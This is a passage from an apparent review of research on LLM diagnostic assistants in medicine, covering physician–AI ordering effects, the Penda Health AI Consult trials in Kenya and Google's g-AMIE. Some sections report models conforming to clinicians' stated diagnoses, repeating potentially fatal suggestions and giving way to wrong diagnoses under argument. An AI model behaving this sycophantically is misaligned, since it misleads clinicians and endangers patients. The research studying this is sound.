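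A Chinese study gives some evidence of this kind, but it goes against the expected pattern. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, an LLM that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. PULSE's leading diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case themselves before seeing PULSE's output (serial use). Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output beside the case from the start (concurrent use).

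Final accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% in the serial group and 45% to 62% in the concurrent group. But the serial users' final answers correlated more strongly with PULSE's (0.72 to 0.88) than the concurrent users' did (0.29 to 0.75).

Physicians may be right to agree often with a good adviser, so counting what happened when they disagreed is more useful. The counts below are derived from the published percentages.

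| Out of 82 cases, per physician | Serial (own diagnosis first) | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, PULSE wrong | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |
| PULSE right, physician wrong | 4 to 10 | 6 to 20 |

In the 35 cases where PULSE was wrong, physicians who had formed their own opinion first ended up right in at most three. Physicians who had its answer from the start avoided more of its errors but also adopted fewer of its correct answers. Perhaps physicians treat the AI's answer as a correction when they see it after finishing a case, and as one more piece of information when they have it from the start.

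Huang and colleagues did not randomly assign physicians to the two groups, and the groups were tiny and contained different people, so the study cannot establish that the order caused the difference. It does suggest that writing down a diagnosis first offers little protection if the physician then gives it up whenever the AI disagrees.

### The physician can also steer the AI

Putting the physician first has another drawback when the AI can see what the physician wrote, because the AI may repeat it. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the first version of the Everett paper, quotes an instruction telling the model to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input", but the model often failed to comply. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them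 and 3% of the time when it had not. Physicians in the AI-second group were therefore often reading advice that partly repeated their own thinking, which may have made it less useful to them.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect across 21 configurations of eight models. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and ran each case 20 times under every condition. First the model received only the case. Then it received the case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis. The list was either an expert's, which included the correct diagnosis, or a misleading one, which omitted it and gave next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

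With the expert list, the model shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. The correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often, though a model could achieve that just by copying the expert list. With the misleading list, the correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average. Results ranged from a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, to no loss for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

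The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had graded each misleading next step by the harm it could do. Of the steps that could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%. A physician who has proposed a harmful step may see it again in what looks like an independent plan and take this as confirmation.

Arguing with the model can be equally misleading. In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician dispute the model's diagnosis, arguing for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. The last column of the table divides the first figure by the second.

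| | Model wrong: gives way to the right diagnosis | Model right: gives way to a wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% | about 4 |

The ratio indicates how much a physician can learn when the model switches to the physician's diagnosis. Suppose a physician and a model disagree, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o then switches, the chance that the physician is right rises from 50% to 51%. If GPT-5 with reasoning switches, the chance rises to about 80%. But GPT-5 with reasoning is also much harder to correct, since it kept its diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the disputes in which it was wrong. Newer models have replaced all of these, so a hospital would need to measure the same two rates for the model it uses.

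An AI that has been given the physician's diagnosis is therefore not an independent check of the kind used in double reading. Its agreement may mean very little, although its disagreement can still be informative. The simplest remedy is for the physician to write down a diagnosis without showing it to the model, give the model only the facts of the case, and then compare the two opinions. Neither opinion can then influence the other, whereas the AI-second procedure in the Everett trial depended on the model following an instruction to ignore what it had been shown. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend a weaker version, in which the physician gets the AI's list before entering any reasoning.

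Even then, the facts reflect the physician's judgment, because the physician chose which questions to ask and which findings to record. A referral that begins "suspected heart failure" already contains a diagnosis. This influence is harder to avoid in systems that comment on a clinician's finished notes, such as AI Consult in Kenya.

When the model has to see the physician's opinion, stating doubt helps. In the three models tested, adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the misleading input restored most or all of the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of expert input. Another remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average across all the models, they then repeated 5.3% of the potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%, and kept 73% of the helpful steps. Hospitals would have to pay for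 20 runs instead of one.

### Citations make advice more persuasive, right or wrong

Developers often add citations so that physicians can check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians working in dermatology used these citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered unaided, then saw the answer chosen by CORA, an LLM that searches guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

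Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, because it would have risen further if the 46 physicians had always copied CORA instead of using their judgement. By the study's counts, CORA was right in about 87.5% of these decisions.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures of how well physicians judged CORA's advice. "Relative AI reliance" is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were initially wrong and CORA was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and CORA was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both. A user who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians scored 64% and 65%, but these figures varied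 greatly depending on how they had judged the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct diagnosis or treatment in 15 of 23 decisions. A cited passage may discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

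These figures do not show that adding citations caused the change. Every answer came with citations, and the two columns reflect the physicians' ratings, made after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already inclined to accept an answer may judge its sources generously. The lower row is also based on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%.

Relying on citations also made some sense. In the left-hand column, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions (84%), so changing one's answer was usually the better choice. In the right-hand column, it was still right in 50 of 75. Physicians there rejected 33 correct answers, more than twice the 15 wrong ones they accepted because of a citation. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, too little trust would have done more harm in this group than too much. But when a doctor abandons a right answer because of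 the AI's advice, the AI has harmed the patient, and a hospital may reasonably give that error more weight.

Other work suggests that the mere presence of evidence is partly what persuades people. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's trust in an LLM's answers even when researchers had chosen the citations at random, although the participants were not experts. They propose that systems should warn users when a search has found little and state whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. To test the effect of citations directly, researchers could randomly pair right and wrong answers with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none.

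### Wrong advice and stated confidence

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice more cleanly by supplying it on purpose. Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised experiment from 2023 in which deliberately biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not prevent this. In a later study cited by Chanda and colleagues, flawed LLM suggestions reduced accuracy even though the participants had been trained in AI literacy.

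Labelling advice as coming from an AI may not make physicians more cautious about it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed they came from an AI or a human specialist.

Physicians and models can make the same mistake separately, so it is easy to overestimate how often a physician follows a wrong suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed this by running the AI in every consultation but showing its output in only some, chosen at random. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while the AI listened and updated a list of possible diagnoses.

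When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 19 of 47 where it was hidden. After adjustment, the rates were 55.8% and 38.8%. Seeing the advice might explain the 17-point difference, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). Doctors who had not seen the AI's answer often made the same error, so they would often have failed to catch it.

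Displaying an LLM's confidence could help physicians resist a diagnosis marked 40% and accept one marked 95%, but only if the LLM is calibrated. The confidence score would also make the advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues expect these scores to have the same weakness as citations, because physicians may respond to them whether or not they are valid. Neither their study nor the Everett trial displayed confidence scores. The nearest evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which withholding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more conditions.

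### Certified software that saved time

In September 2026, several outlets reported that certified diagnostic software made doctors faster but no more accurate. The reports were based on the ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted on the preprint server medRxiv at the end of August. The trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant that in March 2025 received the European Union's CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use. It randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to use either the assistant or conventional resources on three published cases of rare rheumatic disease. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

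| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional resources |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, before using the resource | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, after using it | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Mean time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The difference in time was highly significant, but neither difference in final accuracy was significant. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), which also gives the figures from before the physicians used either resource, concludes that the push to use AI in complex specialties may rest on a "psychological illusion of safety". The trial does not support a claim that broad. Prof. Valmed working alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same rate as its users. A tool that is wrong two times in three can do little to improve its users' accuracy, and with only three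 cases, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. The trial does show that certification does not guarantee that a tool will improve diagnosis.

Physicians using the AI improved by 11 percentage points over their first answers, and the control group, which used conventional resources, improved by 12. Without the control group, the AI would have seemed responsible for the whole 11-point gain. The study of CORA had no such group, and its physicians gave their first answers without any resources, so part of their 12-point gain may also have come from reconsidering the cases with something to read.

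Physicians in ALLIANCE were also overconfident. Before using Prof. Valmed, their average confidence in their diagnoses was 39%, but they were right 22% of the time. Afterwards, their confidence was 57% and their accuracy 33%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. The same pattern appeared in the control group, so the AI did not create it. But an assistant that leaves physicians overconfident makes them less likely to order the test that would expose a mistake. Only 36% of Prof. Valmed's users said that mistakes were easy to fix when using it.

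### What the extra minutes buy

Other trials found that an LLM made the work slower. The table gives the differences between working with an LLM and working without one.

| | Accuracy or score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | +2 points (not significant) | −46 seconds (not significant) |
| ALLIANCE, leading diagnosis | −2 points (not significant) | −112 seconds |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, correct diagnosis in top three | +12 points | +35 seconds |
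| Trial of treatment decisions, 92 physicians | +6.5 points | +119 seconds |
| Trial with medical students | higher | +218 seconds |

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports the trial of treatment decisions, which used GPT-4. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) report their trial with students in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*. The students also did better than the model alone.

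In these five trials, accuracy improved only where people spent longer. This may be because weighing a second opinion takes time, and users who save time are mostly substituting the AI's answer for their own search. The tasks differ too much for the table to prove this. When Cusacovich and colleagues accounted for consultation length, the AI's benefit remained, and length had no clear effect on accuracy.

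In their simulated consultations, the average length was 10.7% greater with the AI, at 364 seconds compared with 329. After adjustment, the doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. That is one additional correct list for about every eight consultations, which together took just under five minutes longer. The comparison favours the AI because the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the unassisted doctors look anything up. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

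Most cases in an ordinary clinic are easier, and the extra time may bring no benefit there. The AI appeared to raise accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and to lower it by 8 in the easiest. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked cases by how often the unassisted doctors got them right, with only about three unassisted consultations per case. If three doctors happened to do well on a case, it counted as easy, and the assisted doctors, without the same luck, would tend to look worse on it. Ranking cases by an outside panel's judgement of their difficulty would remove this distortion and show whether a clinic should keep the assistant switched off for routine complaints.

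## Penda Health in Kenya: an AI that reads the notes and warns the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its software, AI Consult, checks the notes of every visit, so clinicians don't have to recognise a difficult case before they can get help. It interrupts them only when it finds a serious problem. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and works without a doctor in the room.

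When AI Consult began in 2024, clinicians who wanted advice pressed a button and chose one of four prompts, as *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes. Over three months they used it in 47% of consultations. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits and found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). The final notes included 67 harmful recommendations. In 118 visits, the clinician's revised notes fully removed a risk present in the first version. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they ignored much of the good advice.

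### One visit from history to treatment

The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs without the clinician pressing a button. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician moves on after finishing one of five parts: the main complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the medication. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

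Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

In one visit that Korom and colleagues reproduce, a mother brought in a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The clinician recorded several watery stools since the morning, no fever, no travel to a malaria area and no sign of dehydration. A stool test found no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic. When the clinician entered the medication, a red alert appeared with the explanation that metronidazole was unnecessary without evidence of a protozoal infection. The clinician removed it and kept the rest of the plan.

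In another visit, a vomiting two-year-old had a blood count that showed anaemia, but the clinician diagnosed only bacterial tonsillitis. A red alert flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis. The alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, although the test for streptococcus was negative, and it stayed in the record.

Penda sets AI Consult's alert levels with written instructions rather than a numerical threshold. The instructions describe how serious a problem must be for a red, yellow or green response, with examples of each, and Penda rewrites the instructions to adjust the number of alerts. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Early versions also gave red alerts for many gaps in the patient's history, but Penda relaxed that rule to avoid alert fatigue. Penda also considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by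 then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda and OpenAI studied the new version at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. After some clinicians left, 57 had access and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

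A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
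|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

The reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between visits to the same clinician, but the other three reductions remained significant.

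Treatment errors occurred in more than half of visits, a strikingly high rate. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that this high baseline and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions in errors. The definition of a treatment error was broad, covering dangerous doses but also minor dosing mistakes and antibiotics with a wider range than the patient needed.

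Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Such random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one. A greater concern is that AI Consult made the notes longer, at about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. The share of visits without a documented examination of the relevant parts of the body fell from 45% to 34%. If a clinician always listens to a child's chest but writes it down only after an alert, the ratings can improve without any improvement in the child's care.

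Fuller notes can't explain all of the improvement, because clinicians with the AI also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines, and raters judged fewer of their main diagnoses wrong (23%, against 27% without it). But the child with anaemia was not typical, because clinicians in both groups missed a relevant additional diagnosis in 27% of visits.

Visits took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. That difference works out to about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though clinicians also avoided other errors in that time.

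### Coaching clinicians to act on red alerts

In February, the first month, diagnostic errors were 6% lower with AI Consult and treatment errors 4% lower, but neither difference was significant. Penda found out why the effect was small by tracking the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last response on any part of the notes was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the software checks the notes again and usually returns yellow or green. If the clinician dismisses the alert and changes nothing, the visit stays red.

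The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, which let Penda compare the two groups. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended still rated red, so clinicians who received the alerts were hardly acting on them.

From March, Penda coached its staff. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers showed clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient collected the medicine, so Penda taught them to write during the visit. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the same period, the reductions in history, diagnosis and treatment errors grew to the figures in the table, but the reduction in testing errors shrank from 14% to 10%.

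Coaching probably helped, but Penda also made the software faster and revised its instructions during the first month, and clinicians had time to get used to it. The study cannot separate these effects.

During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody acted on the alerts, but they did not always appear on screen at that stage, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. In the group without access to AI Consult, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software had also raised red alerts, which the clinician could not see.

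The left-in-red rate has a weakness as a management target, because a clinician can clear an alert by changing the notes without changing the care. Some alerts are also wrong. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Still, the treatment colours were informative. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green, so a green tick gives only limited reassurance. For tests, the colour was unrelated to the error rate.

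The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. The drop is probably partly because the clinicians with AI Consult got better at their work and partly because they learned what the software checks for in the notes.

### The randomised trial

Patients in the 2025 study were also asked eight days later how they felt, but only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better. The difference was not significant.

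*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed around patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical advice to Penda but had no part in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

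The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event, again without knowing which group the patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
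| Admission to hospital or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median visit length | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Antibiotics prescribed for patients with fever | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Malaria test done, among patients given malaria drugs | 26 of 30 (87%) | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Diabetes test done, among patients at risk | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) |
| Average antibiotic spending per patient | $3.71 | $3.85 |

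Although raters found fewer errors with AI Consult, patients' health was not measurably better. Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with AI Consult than without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), which carries NPR's report on the trial, reports this as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not significant, but does not mention that the raw count was higher with AI.

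Adjustment was reasonable because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at some clinics are more likely to return unwell, the raw comparison is misleading. But as in the SCREEN sepsis trial, the benefit appears only after adjustment, and here even the adjusted result is compatible with no effect.

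The same trial again found that clinicians wrote better notes with AI Consult. Physicians rated the written diagnoses and treatment plans from a sample of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases its headline on this result.

Other effects were small. Visits were very slightly longer with the AI, though the medians were the same. The earlier study, by contrast, found a gap of more than three minutes. The trial did not report the total number of tests, and found no clear difference in testing for malaria or diabetes. Clinicians with AI Consult prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often as those without it. After adjustment, their patients' antibiotics cost $0.15 less per visit, compared with $0.04 for running the model.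 This comparison was unplanned and leaves out the cost of building the software and supporting the staff who use it.

### Too few patients, or too small an effect?

Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored it, told NPR that treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care" and that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for rare events such as admissions and deaths.

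This explains only part of the result. The researchers say that failures were rarer than expected, but their sample-size calculation assumed a rate of 2% without AI, which is what occurred. They had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, but AI Consult did not halve treatment failures. On their assumptions, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, which is close to the adjusted estimate.

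Even a real reduction in errors could have only a small effect on treatment failures. Physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in 57% of visits without AI, yet only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Coughs, colds and mild diarrhoea usually clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error and AI Consult prevented one error in eight, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.75%, which is about 12 fewer failures in the AI group. The effect could be larger if red alerts mainly prevent the most dangerous errors, and smaller if many failures have causes other than clinician error.

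Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. The child with anaemia might be healthier months later, and avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic helps slow the spread of resistance but doesn't speed that patient's recovery. The patient may even be less satisfied without it. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. An outcome that counts return visits could therefore make better prescribing look worse, although physicians reviewed each case in the trial.

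Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's existing quality programme left little room for improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the error rates in the earlier study, unless many of those errors were trivial.

How clinicians responded to alerts probably mattered more. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases, so they must have faulted many who followed only part of the advice.

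The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network and with a new random assignment. Any control clinicians who had spent weeks using the tool in the earlier study would have kept what they learned, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

### When a physician examines the same patient

AI may also improve notes much more than it improves care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. They argue that reviewers who have only the notes can judge whether a record is consistent, but cannot know what the clinician failed to notice or write down.

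Community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a plan for each and revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician then examined each patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later the physician compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one. The researchers used 491 visits for this comparison because a software error had kept the two plans in the same order in the earlier visits.

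The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more disease.

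The health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. AI Consult may do better, because clinical officers in Kenya have more training than these health workers and Penda had spent months refining its alerts. Still, the Nigerian results are a strong reason not to treat better-rated notes as proof of better care.

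An LLM that reads only the notes also misses anything the clinician did not ask about or record. In three of the 12 patient safety reports that staff filed in the 2025 Penda study, AI Consult could not have helped because the notes lacked the necessary details or the patient had left before care was complete. But missing information is only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but the improvement closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

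An alert can prompt a clinician to gather missing information. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. She got a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She finds about half of the recommendations helpful and says the others are rarely wrong.

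Outside experts drew different lessons from the trial. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University told NPR that the trial was important because it went beyond simulated tests. But he expects AI to help most by giving more people access to care, which the trial did not study. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight. Mateen still expects an "important incremental effect" and is working to introduce the tool in other countries.

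A future trial could look for that effect among patients whose first set of notes triggers a red alert, since it is most likely to occur in them. The software can run silently in the control group, so researchers could identify the same kind of patient there. Treatment failures should be more common among these patients, so the trial could be smaller. It would need to finish before clinicians learned to avoid the alerts, or the two groups would no longer be comparable.

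## g-AMIE: a physician approves the diagnosis after the AI has interviewed the patient

At Penda, a clinician examines the patient and an AI checks the notes. Google's g-AMIE reverses these roles. It interviews the patient by text chat and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, which a primary care physician checks later without having met the patient. The patient gets no diagnosis or advice until the physician approves it.

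Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, modelled this arrangement on how experienced physicians oversee nurse practitioners (NPs) and physician assistants (PAs). They wanted to avoid live supervision, which limits the number of patients to the number of physicians free at that moment. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, for example, a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes.

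### The interview and the draft

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's LLM system for medical conversations, and the "g" in g-AMIE stands for "guardrailed". g-AMIE divides the work among three agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

The dialogue agent conducts the interview in three phases. It first asks about the patient's main complaint, other symptoms and medical history, and before each reply it updates a summary of the patient's answers. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, or reaches a turn limit, it asks questions that could distinguish between those diagnoses. Finally, it gives the patient its summary, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the conversation.

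A second agent then writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). It writes the first two parts from the transcript, uses them to work out the assessment and plan, and finally writes the patient a message in plain language.

The third agent, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, making up to three attempts. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a test, drug or referral, that is specific to the patient. They tell the dialogue agent not to give any, but it may still do so when worried patients ask, because the model is trained to be helpful.

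Its instructions include 11 examples from earlier AMIE conversations. Three medical students had labelled 1,309 turns from these conversations, with 80% agreement. The model correctly classified 96% of the turns not used as examples. However, the labels treated as correct came from the two students who agreed most with each other, so the task was probably easier than judging advice in general.

If applied literally, the ban would also stop g-AMIE from telling a patient with crushing chest pain to go to hospital at once. A clinic would need a separate way to handle emergencies during the interview.

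### A review screen designed with physicians

Before building the review screen, the researchers held hour-long video sessions with ten outpatient physicians. Each physician described how they make decisions from patient records, then spent 20 minutes sketching an ideal screen. All of them wanted a SOAP note and access to the whole conversation, and they also asked to edit the AI's text.

The physician works on a screen called the "clinician cockpit", which shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit every part of the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Physicians who later used the screen found these two options too limited and wanted to be able to phone the patient, schedule tests or call an ambulance.

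### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 scenarios. Patient actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with an NP or PA. Each of the two human groups had 20 clinicians. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians interviewed by text chat and were not allowed to give advice. They wrote their own notes and messages.

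Twenty more experienced primary care physicians reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. Another 19 physicians, who had the correct answers for each scenario, rated the interviews, the drafts and the reviewers' decisions.

| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | NPs and PAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
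| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind g-AMIE, judged whether the leading diagnosis was correct, which might have favoured g-AMIE. But the independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher than those of both human groups. The raters found no interview in which g-AMIE had definitely given advice. In one doubtful case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed blood pressure log. Only one person judged each interview, and the students' labels show that people disagree about what counts as advice.

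The human groups were at a disadvantage. Physicians normally test possible diagnoses as they talk, tell patients what they think, and speak instead of typing. They had no training in withholding their opinions. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities" and describe the workflow as designed around AI. The table is good evidence that g-AMIE can do this unusual job, but it provides little evidence of how g-AMIE compares with a clinician in an ordinary consultation. That comparison would have required physicians to see the same 60 patients in their usual way.

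### The physicians' edits did not improve the diagnoses

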